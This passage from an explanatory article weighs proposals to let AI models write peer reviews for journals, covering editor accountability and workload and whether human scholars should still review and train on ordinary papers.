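Human reviewing is not very accountable either. An author who loses a year to an anonymous reviewer's false criticism usually has no remedy. King and Worthington include "opacity and little accountability" among its faults. In practice, the editor answers for a decision, and still would under their proposal. The author's letter would also give authors the right to respond, which the UC Davis researchers recommend. Journals could go further and publish the AI reviews and the letter with each accepted paper, so readers could see which criticisms the editor dismissed.

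Editors may end up accountable in name only. An editor who handles 300 papers a year might need two hours to read each one with its two AI reviews and the author's letter. That adds up to 600 hours, or 15 full working weeks, for someone who probably also teaches and does research. Editors with less time will be tempted to follow the AI's advice. Journals that save money on finding reviewers should spend some of it on editors' time.

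### Should scholars still review?

Turner would leave the decision to publish with an accountable editor and wants trusted human reviewers to advise that editor. This would keep human reviewers more involved than King and Worthington propose, since they would call on them only for hard cases.

Yiqing Xu, a political scientist at Stanford, responded to the study the day after it appeared by suggesting a different way to reduce the work, 字母榜 reports. Xu said that experts should still take part in reviewing but no longer need to write 1,500-word reports. An editor might send an expert the paper and the AI review, and ask only which criticisms matter and what the AI missed.

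This would use the expert's time well if the AI review is as accurate as the Harvard study suggests and the expert notes the paper's main problem before opening the AI review.

Zou also wants people to make the final editorial decisions, but said in March that this might change as AI improves. Turner's reason for having the editor decide is that someone has to be accountable, and that would still apply if AI improved.

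Erz makes a more fundamental objection. The Harvard paper invites the conclusion that people need not review papers if a model can do it more efficiently, and Erz rejects this. Erz accepts that language models are excellent at reviewing papers, and does not object to the paper's methods or main claim. But Erz sides with those who think peer review must remain a human undertaking, and sees the issue as a question about what science is for.

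The Harvard study is strong evidence for handing much of reviewing to AI if the purpose of reviewing is to produce a list of useful comments. But reviewing also makes researchers read new work closely, including work they would never have chosen. It is one way researchers argue about their field's standards and young researchers learn to recognise a bad argument. Comparing finished reviews can't measure these benefits, however good the model is.

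This argument would be stronger if current peer review did these things well. An overworked junior researcher who skims a paper learns little from it. Fewer, more careful human reviews might serve the purpose better.

But those reviews could not all be of hard cases, because a graduate student who has never reviewed an ordinary paper will struggle with one on which an author and two AI models disagree. A good place to start would be the random sample of easy papers, which a journal would need anyway to check its AI.
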